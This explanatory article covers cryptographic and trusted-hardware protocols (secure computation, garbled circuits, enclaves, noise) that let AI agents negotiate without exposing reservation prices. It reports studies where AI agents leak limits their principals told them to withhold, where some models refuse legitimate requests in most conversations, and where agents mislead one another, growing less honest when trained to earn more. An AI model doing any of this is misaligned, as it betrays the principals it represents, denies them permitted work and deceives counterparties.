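# Cryptographic and trusted-hardware protocols that let AI agents negotiate without revealing secrets

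## Two private-negotiation problems and the tools for solving them

Private-negotiation protocols let two parties find out whether a deal is possible without revealing to each other information that would hurt them if it is not. The parties may be people, companies or governments, and they increasingly negotiate through AI agents. An AI agent, usually a large language model with instructions and tools, acts for a principal, the person or organisation it represents. Li and Shi (2026) list products that already work this way in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* Pine AI, where Li works, negotiates bills and cancels subscriptions by phone for its customers, and a Google service calls small businesses to ask about prices and availability.

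The protocols draw on cryptography and trusted hardware. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have worked on ways for mistrustful parties to compute a joint result from data that neither shows the other. More recently, chip makers have built processors that isolate a program from the operator of the machine it runs on. Parties using these processors have to trust the manufacturer and whoever guards the computer, whereas the cryptographic approach requires trust in mathematics.

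Negotiators face two secrecy problems. In the first, each side has a secret number, and both want to learn only whether the numbers leave room for a deal. In the second, one side has a secret idea, and the other wants to judge it before paying. A tool that solves the first problem may not help much with the second.

### Whether a deal exists

A house sale illustrates the first problem. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared how humans and AIs bargained over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would take no less than $225,000. These are their limit prices (economists say reservation prices), and each party wants to hide its own more than any other number. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off, and the midpoint is $230,000. In general, a deal is possible when the buyer's limit is at least as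 high as the seller's, but neither party can see both limits. In the formal version of the game in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the buyer and seller have to infer from the bargaining whether their acceptable price ranges overlap, and by how much.

Hiding the limit matters because the price determines how the buyer and seller split the $10,000 overlap. A seller who learns that the buyer will go to $235,000 can hold out for $234,900. If the limits do not overlap, revealing the buyer's limit can still hurt the buyer later, since the two may negotiate over another house or the seller may tell a rival bidder the figure.

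Agents give away limits in ordinary conversation, most simply when someone asks. In one of Li and Shi's examples, a used-car buyer asks for the lowest price the seller would take, and the seller's agent reveals the $12,000 minimum it was instructed to withhold. Li and Shi tested 13 leading models on situations like this, using test cases written after the design was final. The better-behaved group leaked some withheld fact in 18 percent of conversations and a private limit in 9 percent, averaged over prompts with and without explicit instructions to stay loyal. A smaller group leaked in only about 1 percent, but mostly because those models refused legitimate requests in 82 percent of conversations. Shah and colleagues saw the same weakness in the house sale, where sellers running on three small OpenAI models often disclosed their limits early, against instructions.

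Better models will presumably blurt out fewer secrets. But even a discreet negotiator has to respond to direct questions, and Bitterly and Schweitzer (2020), in *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions*, explain why every plain response has a drawback. An honest answer gives away money, a lie puts the speaker's reputation at risk, and an open refusal damages trust and liking.

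Offers leak too, even between negotiators who never discuss their limits. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, studied an agent that raises its offers by a fixed rule:

offer in round *t* = opening offer + (limit − opening offer) × (*t* / *T*)^α

Here *T* is the number of rounds and α sets how early the concessions come. Suppose the house buyer's agent follows this rule with ten rounds and α = 1, and opens at $215,000. Its fourth offer is $223,000. A seller who knows the rule can divide the $8,000 rise by 0.4 to get $20,000, then add that to the opening offer to find the buyer's limit, $235,000. The seller learns this limit before the buyer has made an offer that the seller could accept.

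A real opponent would not know the rule and would have to learn it from past deals. Rani trained three standard prediction programs on simulated negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. They placed the hidden budget within 5 percent of that range, or about $300, in 82 to 83 percent of cases, while always guessing the average succeeds about 10 percent of the time. The 83 percent is probably near the maximum, because every simulated negotiator followed the same rule, which ends exactly at the limit, and people and language models haggle less regularly. But the leak is hard to dismiss, and encrypting the limit does not prevent it. In Rani's example, an agent keeps a $3,000 insurance budget cryptographically hidden, but its offers of $2,600, $2,850 and $2,950 rise in shrinking steps that point to the budget. Either the comparison has to happen without a visible series of offers, or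 the whole negotiation has to move somewhere neither principal can watch.

### Having a secret judged before anyone pays for it

An inventor who wants money from an investor faces a different problem. The inventor is selling the secret itself, whereas the secret in the house sale was a number that mattered because of the deal. The investor will not pay for the secret without seeing it.

The economist Kenneth Arrow described the difficulty, which later literature calls the disclosure paradox. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), he wrote of information offered for sale that "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", by which time the purchaser has got it for nothing and can't give it back. Arrow thought that buyers would fall back on rough criteria, such as the average past value of that class of information, which puts anyone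 selling a much better than average idea at a disadvantage.

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the paradox with John Harrison, the English clockmaker who built a timepiece accurate enough to find longitude at sea. Once Harrison had shown it to the officials in charge of the reward, he had little left to bargain with. He waited about forty years and needed George III's help to collect. Other inventors anticipate this and keep their inventions secret. *NDAI* cites a study by Dushnitsky and Shaver of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which found that many partnerships never form because the entrepreneur fears imitation.

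The usual remedy is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the listener promises not to use the secret or pass it on. The listener can still do both, and the inventor can only bring a claim afterwards, which requires noticing the misuse, gathering evidence, going to court and showing harm. In principle, the inventor would have to watch every use that anyone might make of the idea. The investor also has reasons to dislike an NDA, since signing means accepting legal liability before knowing whether the idea is worth hearing. Patents offer firmer rights but require publication, and competitors can then design around them, as Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall*. Arrow had already called legal property rights only a partial barrier, partly because nobody can sharply define an item of information and distinguish it from similar ones.

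### The perfectly trusted intermediary

Both problems would disappear if the parties had a go-between they could trust completely. The buyer and seller would each privately tell this person their limit price, and the go-between would announce "deal" or "no deal", perhaps with a price, and forget the rest. The inventor would show the go-between the invention, and the go-between would give the investor only a verdict. Real brokers, lawyers and auctioneers do some of this work, but they remember what they hear, and some have friends who could profit from it.

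In *The God Protocols*, Szabo (1997) imagined the ideal intermediary as a deity who computes the right answer and never reveals the parties' secrets. He wrote that cryptographers had found ways for the parties to simulate such an intermediary among themselves. His example is a simpler version of the house sale. Alice submits a bid and Bob an asking price, and the shared program has one instruction, "A greater than B?". A slightly longer program could also set the price, for instance by splitting the difference.

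Cryptographers define security by comparing a protocol with the imaginary intermediary. In the ideal world, the parties send their inputs to an incorruptible third party and receive their results. In the real world, they have no such third party and exchange messages according to the protocol. The protocol is secure if a cheating party can't learn anything, or distort the outcome in any way, that it couldn't in the ideal world. Someone planning a negotiation can therefore start by asking whether the arrangement would be acceptable if a perfectly honest person ran it, and consider the cryptography later.

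The security definition covers only what the process reveals, so even a flawless protocol can announce a result that lets one side work out the other's secret. The protocol also doesn't make anyone truthful. A buyer can enter a false limit of $228,000, just as they could give that false limit to the intermediary.

Protocols differ in how much cheating they withstand. Semi-honest security assumes that each party follows the protocol, though it may save every message and search them later for secrets. Malicious security holds even if a party departs from the protocol, for example by altering its software or sending malformed messages. An opposing agent normally runs on its principal's computers, where the principal can change it at will, so semi-honest security alone is a weak guarantee between commercial rivals.

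### The tools

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is the most direct replacement for the intermediary. It lets parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only its output. In the house sale, the function compares the two limit prices. Two parties commonly compute it with a garbled circuit, an encrypted form of a logic circuit. No machine ever holds both prices in readable form, so no intermediary has to forget them afterward.

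Private set intersection (PSI) is a specialised form of MPC for lists. It lets two parties learn which items their lists share, or how many, and nothing about the rest. A manufacturer could find out which parts on its purchasing list a supplier has in stock, without revealing the full list or seeing the supplier's full catalogue.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A house buyer could use one to prove that their bank balance exceeds the asking price while keeping the balance private. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that whoever makes the proof must hold all the hidden data in readable form. Two rivals who each hold half of the data and will not show it to each other therefore need MPC, which does not ordinarily produce a proof that an outsider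 could check later.

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows computation on data without decrypting it. An investor could run a test on an encrypted design and get an encrypted answer without seeing the design. The parties must agree beforehand on who will hold the key that decrypts the answer.

An enclave is a program or virtual machine in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the processor isolates from the machine's operator. On an ordinary computer, the operating system and whoever controls it can read the memory of any program it runs, but the processor denies them access to an enclave's memory. Many phones use a TEE to guard the face template that unlocks them, and server processors now offer the same kind of protection for whole virtual machines. Data inside the enclave is in readable form, so programs, including large language models, run at close to normal speed. The potential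 attacker is the host, meaning whoever operates the machine, including its system software and physical premises. According to Allen and colleagues, manufacturers design these systems to withstand hostile software but do not promise the same against someone with physical access to the hardware.

An enclave's isolation does little for a remote party who cannot tell what software is running inside. Attestation addresses this with a report, signed with a key rooted in the processor, that identifies the software the enclave started with. An inventor can check that the report matches the program both sides agreed on before sending the secret.

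### What an AI agent adds

Szabo recognized in 1997 that his virtual intermediary can do only what its program specifies, so it cannot replace a human go-between who contributes insight or knowledge. This limitation hardly matters for comparing two prices, but it matters for judging an invention, because nobody can write down in advance a formula that separates good inventions from bad ones.

Proving selected facts about the invention does not solve this problem, because the buyer may not know which facts to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the item on offer lifts 10,000 pounds and burns very little gasoline. The buyer pays and receives an elephant. Every proved statement was true, but the buyer had not thought to ask whether the item needs 40 gallons of water a day. Someone who could see the whole item would have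 known to ask. A language model can fill this role because it can read a design, a laboratory notebook or source code and judge it without a formula.

An agent's copy of a secret can be deleted after inspection, whereas a human expert would remember it. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, used this difference to build a simulated marketplace for passages from 725 research papers. Sellers' agents sent the full text and a price. The buyer's agent read the text and decided whether to buy it, and the system then erased anything it had not bought from its memory. Buyers who could inspect the text before paying got better answers to their questions than buyers who saw only titles.

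In that experiment, the marketplace controlled every agent's memory, so it could guarantee that they forgot. Outside a simulation, the investor runs the investor's agent and can keep a log or a second copy of the agent that still holds the secret. Schlegel and Sun therefore treat forgetting as a commitment that needs enforcement, and propose using enclaves to enforce it. Attestation shows both sides beforehand that the program will delete the secret, and isolation keeps anyone from copying it out before then. This is conditional disclosure, in which a secret is examined inside an enclave and leaves it only if both sides agree to a deal. If the host finds a way to read the enclave's memory while the agents are still negotiating, it can copy the secret before the program deletes it.

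## Deciding what the result may reveal

Before choosing among these tools, the parties have to decide what their imaginary intermediary should announce. Each party can combine the announcement with its own input to infer something about the others' inputs. *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018) points out that MPC cannot prevent this, and that the remedy is to compute a different function. *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) notes that the same leak arises when the parties hand their inputs to a trusted person or to secure hardware. Cryptographers call it "acceptable leakage", meaning only that the parties accepted it when they chose the function.

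### Three outputs for the house sale

The smallest useful output is a yes or no. If the buyer will pay up to $235,000 and the seller will accept as little as $225,000, the program reports that a deal is possible. The seller learns that the buyer would pay at least $225,000, the buyer learns that the seller would accept $235,000 or less, and neither learns how far apart their limits are. They still have no price, and if their agents haggle over one, their offers can reveal the limits that the program kept secret. A yes-or-no check is most useful when a deal is unlikely, because a "no" ends the negotiation before anyone makes an offer.

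The program could also set the price by announcing the midpoint of the two limits, $230,000, whenever they overlap, but each side could then calculate the other's limit. The buyer doubles the price to get $460,000 and subtracts their own limit of $235,000, which leaves the seller's limit, $225,000. If *p* is the price, *b* the buyer's limit and *s* the seller's, the buyer calculates *s* = 2*p* − *b* and the seller calculates *b* = 2*p* − *s*. This may not matter to two strangers who will never trade again, but a supplier who renews a contract every year would start the next round with its limit exposed.

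An outsider who sees only the price learns much less. The midpoint is half of a sum, and *On the generic structures of the protocols for quantum auction* (2026) calculates how much a sum reveals about the numbers in it. The sum of two independent whole numbers between 0 and 99 reveals 0.721 of the 6.6 bits needed to identify each number. With 50 numbers, the sum reveals only 0.015 bits about each. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (2022), which examined calculations of average salaries, also found that each person's protection grows with the number of participants. In a two-party negotiation, each party already knows its own number, so the midpoint reveals all 6.6 bits of the other party's number.

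A random public price reveals less. The program draws the price uniformly between $200,000 and $260,000, each side accepts or refuses it, and the program announces only whether both accepted. The house sells if the price lands between $225,000 and $235,000, which happens one time in six. If the price is $230,000, the seller learns that the buyer would pay at least that much. If it is $245,000, the seller accepts, the sale fails, and the seller learns that the buyer's limit is lower. The buyer learns nothing about the seller, because the buyer's own refusal was enough to prevent the sale.

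The drawback is that the parties miss a deal worth $10,000 five times out of six. They can improve the odds by narrowing the range. If both conclude from recent sales of similar houses that the price belongs between $220,000 and $240,000, the chance of a deal rises to one in two.

### Finding a limit by asking repeatedly

A single yes or no reveals little, but a party who can rerun the check with different numbers can find the other side's exact limit. Suppose limits are whole thousands from $201,000 to $260,000, which makes 60 possibilities. To find the buyer's limit, the seller enters $231,000 as its own and gets a yes, so the buyer's limit is at least $231,000. The seller then enters $246,000 (no), $239,000 (no), $235,000 (yes), $237,000 (no) and $236,000 (no), which leaves only $235,000. Each answer roughly halves the possibilities, so six runs are enough for up to 64 prices. Using finer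 prices barely protects the buyer, since 16 runs would find the limit to the dollar.

Each of the six runs may be perfectly secure. Cryptographers call a protocol composable if running it many times, or alongside other protocols, leaks nothing beyond the outputs. *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (2023) points out that composability does not help when the outputs themselves reveal private data. In the salary calculations, later runs continued to leak information about a participant who had not joined them.

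The simplest defence is to allow one run per buyer and item. Whoever enforces this limit has to know who the parties are, because a company could come back under another name or send a subsidiary. The limit also prevents honest parties from correcting a mistake, or from trying again after a bank agrees to lend the buyer more.

Charging for each run makes probing expensive. Knowing the buyer's limit could earn the house seller at most $5,000 more than a sale at the midpoint. Six runs at $500 each cost $3,000, so a seller might still pay for them, but six runs at $1,000 each would cost $6,000, more than the seller could gain. A deposit paid in advance ensures that the fees can be collected. But honest parties would also have to pay $1,000 to learn that their limits don't overlap, and some of them won't bother.

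Under binding acceptance, a yes commits both sides to the price the seller entered. The search above would then end at the first answer, with the house sold for $231,000. On its own, though, this rule lets a patient seller start at $260,000 and come down by $1,000 at a time, selling the house on the 26th run for the buyer's full $235,000. This is ordinary hard bargaining, and the most successful model in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* did much the same. In a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, it opened far from its own limit and then conceded to close the deal. Binding acceptance therefore works only with a cap on runs, and it also makes an agent's mistakes contractually binding.

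The program can also make its answers unreliable on purpose. Suppose it gives the right answer three times in four and the wrong one otherwise. A seller who gets a yes can no longer be sure that the buyer's limit is above the number entered. Differential privacy is the standard measure of this kind of protection. A randomised program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring secrets θ and θ′ (two limits no more than a chosen distance apart, say) and any set *S* of possible outputs,

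Pr[output in *S*, given θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output in *S*, given θ′] + δ

When δ is zero, any output is at most e^ε times as likely with one secret as with the other. A small ε means each output is almost equally likely with either secret. For the unreliable yes-or-no program, the largest ratio is ¾ divided by ¼, which is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

These privacy losses add up over repeated runs. After six runs, ε can reach 6.6, and the evidence can favour one limit over another by a factor of 729. Noise therefore slows a prober down, but a cap on runs is still needed. Noise also gives a quarter of honest pairs the wrong answer, whether or not they could trade.

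### Why traders shade their numbers

So far the buyer and seller have entered their real limits, but no protocol makes them do so, even one with malicious security. Under the midpoint rule, either side can sometimes get a better price by lying. If the house buyer enters $229,000 instead of $235,000, the price falls from $230,000 to $227,000. But if the seller's limit turns out to be $230,000, the lie prevents a sale that both wanted.

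AI agents also mislead each other about their limits when they bargain. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five models bargain over groceries for up to six rounds, setting the price at the midpoint once the two offers crossed. One of the five, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, also graded the agents' honesty about their limits from 0 to 4, where 2 means withholding information without lying. When neither side knew the other's limit, the average grades ranged from 0.96 to 1.81. The agents seldom lied outright but often misled each other, and training them to earn more made them less honest.

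A cleverer rule than the midpoint might be expected to remove the reason to lie. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no rule can do this without giving up something else. They considered one buyer, one seller and one object. Each trader knows their own limit and sees the other's as a random draw from a range. The draws are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the two ranges overlap. No trading rule can then satisfy all of these conditions:

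- each side does best by reporting its true limit, provided the other side does too;
- neither side expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider puts in money;
- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller.

To make the house buyer honest, the program must set a price that doesn't depend on what the buyer enters. It therefore has to charge the lowest figure the buyer could have entered and still got the house, which is the seller's limit of $225,000. To make the seller honest too, it has to pay the seller the highest figure at which the sale would still have gone through, which is the buyer's limit of $235,000. Someone else would have to supply the $10,000 difference.

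The theorem covers haggling as well as sealed bids. For any negotiation, however long, in which both sides follow their best strategies, a program could in principle ask the traders for their true limits, work out how each would have negotiated, and carry out the result. A trader who gains nothing by changing strategy in the original negotiation gains nothing by lying to this program. So if some form of haggling always found the available deal, a program that gave traders no reason to lie could always find it too, and the theorem rules that out.

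The difficulty depends on the assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where the seller's limit is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, each equally likely. At a fixed price of 2, every possible deal happens and neither side has a reason to lie. The difficulty also disappears if both sides already know that a deal exists because the seller's whole range lies below the buyer's. Real negotiators rarely have either kind of certainty, and they would have less need of a protocol if they already knew a deal existed.

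Myerson and Satterthwaite also calculated the loss when both limits are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be 1/6, counting pairs who can't trade as zero. An outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 per pair to bring this about, which is the whole of the average gain. Without a subsidy, the best available result comes from a game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*. The two sides submit sealed offers, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, where each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's,

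seller's offer = (2/3)*s* + 1/4

buyer's offer = (2/3)*b* + 1/12

A buyer with a limit above 1/4 offers less than that limit, and a seller with a limit below 3/4 asks for more. They trade only if the buyer's offer, (2/3)*b* + 1/12, is at least the seller's, (2/3)*s* + 1/4, which simplifies to *b* ≥ *s* + 1/4. If *b* exceeds *s* by less than 1/4, the deal fails even though both sides would have gained. The gap *d* = *b* − *s* has density 1 − *d* when it is positive, so the average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84 percent of the possible 1/6.

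The house sale is one of the deals that are lost. If 0 stands for $200,000 and 1 for $260,000, the limits must be at least $15,000 apart for a sale, but they are only $10,000 apart. The buyer offers $228,333, the seller asks for $231,667, and there is no sale. A secure protocol would correctly compute the same result. When a sale does go through, shading doesn't keep the limits secret. The equilibrium price is *p* = (*b* + *s* + 1/2)/3, so a buyer who knows how sellers shade can work out the seller's limit, *s* = 3*p* − *b* − 1/2.

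### Prices that neither side can influence

A posted price is a public price set in advance, at which trade happens only if both sides agree. Neither side gains by misstating its limit, because its answer doesn't change the price. A seller whose limit is $225,000 can only lose by refusing $230,000 or accepting $220,000. Answering honestly is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other side does. *Robust Trading Mechanisms* (Hagerty and Rogerson, 1987) showed that posted prices are essentially the only trading rules in which both sides have a dominant strategy.

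This result also requires that nobody ever trades at a loss and that the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays (Schwartz and Wen, 2018, *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*). Schwartz and Wen also found a rule that produces larger average gains than any posted price, but under it the buyer can pay more than the seller receives. This is awkward for two companies with no third party to take the surplus, because they could both do better by settling privately.

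Čopič and Ponsatí (2016), in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, proved the result for prices drawn at random, without some of Hagerty and Rogerson's technical assumptions. In one of their examples, a program asks for both limits instead of drawing a random price, and arranges a trade at the midpoint with a probability proportional to the gap between them. The house would then sell for $230,000 one time in six. Both versions give each side the same average payoff for every pair of limits, and honesty is each side's best strategy in both. But whenever the midpoint version produces a sale, each side can calculate the other's limit, whereas a random price shows only that both limits allowed it. Čopič and Ponsatí mention that a posted price reveals little of what the traders know, which economists may regard as a drawback but negotiators with secrets would consider an advantage.

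Ensuring this honesty leads to more missed deals. The rules compare as follows when limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Rule | When the object is sold | Average gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade happens | *b* ≥ *s* | 1/6 | 100% |
| Midpoint of sealed offers, in equilibrium | *b* ≥ *s* + 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | *s* ≤ 1/2 ≤ *b* | 1/8 | 75% |
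| Random price between 0 and 1 | price falls between *s* and *b* | 1/12 | 50% |

A well-chosen fixed price comes fairly close to the midpoint game and does much better than a random price. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows more generally that such a price loses at most half of the possible gains when the median seller's limit is below the median buyer's. For the house, a price of $230,000 from an independent valuation would guarantee a sale, while the asking price of $240,000 would produce none. The parties need to agree on a source for the price that neither of them controls, before either knows what the price will be.

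Public prices also suit agents whose reasoning nobody can predict. The 9/64 figure assumes that both sides find the equilibrium, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that ordinary language models stray far from equilibrium play. Crawford's *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (2015) analysed traders who reason only a few steps ahead about each other. If nobody can observe how many steps a trader takes, only random posted prices still make honesty the best choice.

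An agent may not be honest even when honesty is its best strategy. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. One small Llama model bid its exact value in all 30 trials. Another did so only once in 30, though its bids were usually close. When the price is public, the principal can avoid this problem by using one line of ordinary code, rather than a language model, to check whether $230,000 is within the limit.

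Contracts with several terms are harder. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) showed that with several units or several kinds of goods, even when prices are fixed, no rule can both keep the parties honest and find every worthwhile trade at those prices. *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices* (Hagen and Hernando-Veciana, 2021) extended the posted-price result to such deals, for rules that don't use chance. A manufacturer buying five parts in varying quantities can still use posted prices and answer honestly, but should expect to miss more of the possible gains than the house buyer would.

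### Adding noise to an agent's offers

Sometimes an agent has to haggle anyway, perhaps because the other side won't use a protocol. Rani proposes hiding the limit by adding noise to the offers. The agent calculates each offer from the fixed rule described earlier and then adds a random amount with standard deviation

σ in round *t* = σ_max × (1 − *t*/*T*)^β

where β sets how quickly the noise fades. The offers wander at first and settle down as the deadline approaches. A last step cuts any offer that exceeds the limit back to the limit.

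Rani tested this on 3,000 synthetic negotiations. The noise cut the accuracy of the three prediction programs from about 83 percent to between 33 and 40 percent. The share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 97.0 to 90.4 percent, and negotiations took about 43 percent longer. With four times as much noise, accuracy fell to 26.5 percent, still well above the 10 percent from always guessing the average. The final price divided by the agent's limit rose from 0.890 to 0.908. Rani reports this as a small improvement, but for a buyer it means paying more.

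The privacy figures are probably too favourable. All the data came from one formula, and Rani trained the prediction programs on offers without noise and tested them on offers with it. Rani did let one program, a neural network, adapt to the noise, but its accuracy rose only from 32.5 to 34.1 percent. A different program reached 40.2 percent without adapting, so the adaptation can't have been very effective. The observer was also passive. A real opponent could keep its own offer fixed to see whether the buyer changes theirs, or negotiate with the same buyer repeatedly. Rani leaves both cases to future work.

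Capping offers at the true limit can also leak that limit. In the earlier example, the house buyer's fourth offer out of ten would be $223,000 without noise. Rani's main setting, scaled to the $60,000 range of house prices with β = 1, gives the noise in that round a standard deviation of $9,000. About one time in eleven, the noisy offer would exceed the buyer's limit of $235,000. The agent would then offer exactly $235,000, revealing its limit and offering to pay all of it with six rounds left.

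Rani acknowledges the leak and suggests cutting offers back to a public ceiling set at or above the buyer's limit. The formal proof of differential privacy assumes such a ceiling, so it doesn't cover the version in the experiments. But if the ceiling is above the limit, the agent can offer more than the buyer is willing to pay. The buyer would then have to accept occasional overpayment or back out of some offers, and the theorem doesn't establish how either would affect the negotiation.

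Even with the ceiling, the guarantee is weak. Rani calculates the privacy loss (ε) in a round as the sensitivity (how far the offer could move between neighbouring limits) divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The loss grows as the noise fades and would be infinite if the last round had no noise, so Rani keeps the standard deviation at 0.05 or more. With the sensitivity set to 1, the last round alone has an ε of 20, which allows an offer to be up to 485 million times as likely under one limit as under a neighbouring one. Rani concedes that the total loss may be large and relies instead on the measured drop in accuracy, which is real evidence, but only about the opponents in the simulation.

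Language models may be worse at this kind of inference than Rani's prediction programs. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain with a simulated opponent and estimate its limit, urgency and aggressiveness. For every leading model, the combined error stayed level or grew over ten rounds, mainly because the models misjudged aggressiveness. This weakness does little to protect a secret limit, since the opposing principal can analyze the offers with a statistical program that needs little computing power and runs beside the language model.

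A one-shot protocol replaces the series of offers with a single exchange. Each agent submits its input once and sees one output, so there is no pattern of concessions to analyse, and encrypting the inputs hides everything about them except what the output implies. The output has to settle the price, or the agents will start exchanging offers again after a yes. For the house, the parties could fix a price from an independent valuation and allow one binding run. A success would show each side only that the other's limit allows that price. After a failure, a side that had refused the price would learn nothing about the other's limit.

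## Checking for a deal with secure two-party computation

Comparing two secret numbers is one of the oldest problems in secure computation. In 1982 Andrew Yao described two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. The yes-or-no check for the house sale is the same problem, with limit prices in place of wealth. A few years later Yao introduced garbled circuits, a technique that works for any function a circuit can compute. In *How to Combine Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuits*, Kolesnikov, Sadeghi and Schneider (2009) judged garbled circuits the most efficient solution to the millionaires' problem.

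### Writing the comparison as gates

Circuits work on bits, so each side writes its limit in binary. Kolesnikov and colleagues' circuit goes through the two numbers one position at a time, starting from the right, and carries a running answer *c* from each position to the next:

new *c* = *x* ⊕ ((*x* ⊕ *c*) ∧ (*y* ⊕ *c*))

Here *x* is the buyer's bit and *y* is the seller's. An AND gate (∧) outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an XOR gate (⊕) outputs 1 if exactly one of them is. If the two bits are equal, *c* stays the same, and otherwise it becomes the buyer's bit. The leftmost difference therefore decides the result, and starting with *c* = 1 makes a tie count as a deal.

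In thousands of dollars above $200,000, the buyer's limit is 35 (100011 in binary) and the seller's is 25 (011001). Reading from the right, *c* stays at 1 for the first three positions. It drops to 0 at the fourth and stays there at the fifth, since only the seller has a 1 in those positions. At the sixth, only the buyer has a 1, so *c* returns to 1, which means a deal is possible.

Each bit position takes one AND gate and three XOR gates. A 32-bit comparison, which can handle prices in cents up to about $43 million, needs 32 AND gates.

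### Garbling an AND gate

In the garbled version, one party (say, the buyer's agent) prepares the circuit and the other evaluates it. For every wire (a connection that carries one bit), the buyer's agent picks two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. The seller's agent will see only one label per wire and won't know which bit it stands for.

A posted price of $230,000 makes a good example because it needs only one gate, which outputs 1 if both sides accept. The buyer's agent might choose these labels:

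| Wire | Label for 0 (no) | Label for 1 (yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer accepts | 4837 | 1902 |
| Seller accepts | 7716 | 3059 |
| House sells | 6248 | 9513 |

Real labels are usually 128 bits long. Each wire has one even and one odd label, and chance decides which of them means yes.

The buyer's agent now encrypts the gate's truth table. For each combination of inputs, it feeds the two input labels into a hash function, which turns them into an unpredictable number. It adds that number to the correct output label and keeps the last four digits. (Real schemes use XOR instead of addition, and the hash values here are invented.)

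| Buyer's label | Seller's label | Hash of the two | Output label | Encrypted row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 (yes) | 7716 (no) | 5571 | 6248 | 1819 |
| 1902 (yes) | 3059 (yes) | 0346 | 9513 | 9859 |
| 4837 (no) | 7716 (no) | 2290 | 6248 | 8538 |
| 4837 (no) | 3059 (yes) | 8164 | 6248 | 4412 |

The seller's agent receives only the last column. The rows are always ordered even-even, even-odd, odd-even, odd-odd, so the agent can tell from its two labels which row to decrypt. If both sides accept, it holds 1902 (even) and 3059 (odd), so it decrypts the second row. It hashes the two labels to get 0346 and subtracts that from 9859 to get 9513. It can't decrypt the other rows because it lacks the labels they require.

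In a larger circuit, 9513 would be an input to the next gate. Here it is the result, so the buyer's agent has announced beforehand that an odd label on this wire means a sale. The seller's agent sees that 9513 is odd and sends it back as proof. It could not have faked a sale, because if the answer had been no, it would have held 6248 and had no way to find 9513.

### Getting the seller's labels across

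To evaluate the gate, the seller's agent needs one label for each input. The buyer's agent can send its own label, 1902, because it is a random number that doesn't reveal the buyer's answer. If the seller's agent asked for 3059, however, it would reveal that the seller accepts. Sending both of the seller's labels would avoid this, but the seller's agent could then evaluate the gate twice and see the result for either answer. In the full comparison, it could test every possible price and find the buyer's exact limit.

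Oblivious transfer avoids this problem. The sender has two strings. The chooser receives the one it wants and learns nothing about the other, and the sender doesn't find out which one the chooser received.

In a common design, the buyer's agent picks a random number, and the seller's agent sends back two public encryption keys whose product must equal that number. The seller's agent can generate one public key along with its private key, but this determines the other public key, and the agent can't work out the private key for that one. The buyer's agent encrypts one label under each public key. The seller's agent can decrypt only the label it chose, and the buyer's agent can't tell which one it chose because the two public keys look alike.

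### What a comparison costs

Encrypting all four rows with 128-bit labels takes 64 bytes per gate. XOR gates need no table if the two labels on every wire differ by the same secret number *R*. The evaluator XORs its two input labels, and the result is a valid label for the output.

Zahur, Rosulek and Evans (2015), in *Two Halves Make a Whole*, reduced the AND gate to two rows while keeping XOR gates free. Their half-gates method rewrites the gate with a random bit *r*:

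*a* ∧ *b* = (*a* ∧ *r*) ⊕ (*a* ∧ (*b* ⊕ *r*))

The party preparing the circuit knows *r*. The evaluator can read *b* ⊕ *r* from whether its label is odd or even, which reveals nothing about *b* as long as *r* stays secret. Each of the two smaller AND gates therefore has an input that one of the parties already knows, so it needs only one 16-byte row.

At 32 bytes per gate, the 32 AND gates take 1,024 bytes. The oblivious transfers cost more than the gates. By a formula that Kolesnikov and colleagues give for one protocol, 32 transfers at this level of security take about three kilobytes. With the buyer's own labels, the whole exchange comes to roughly 4.5 kilobytes, far less than a photograph. (Running a language model this way would take vastly more gates.)

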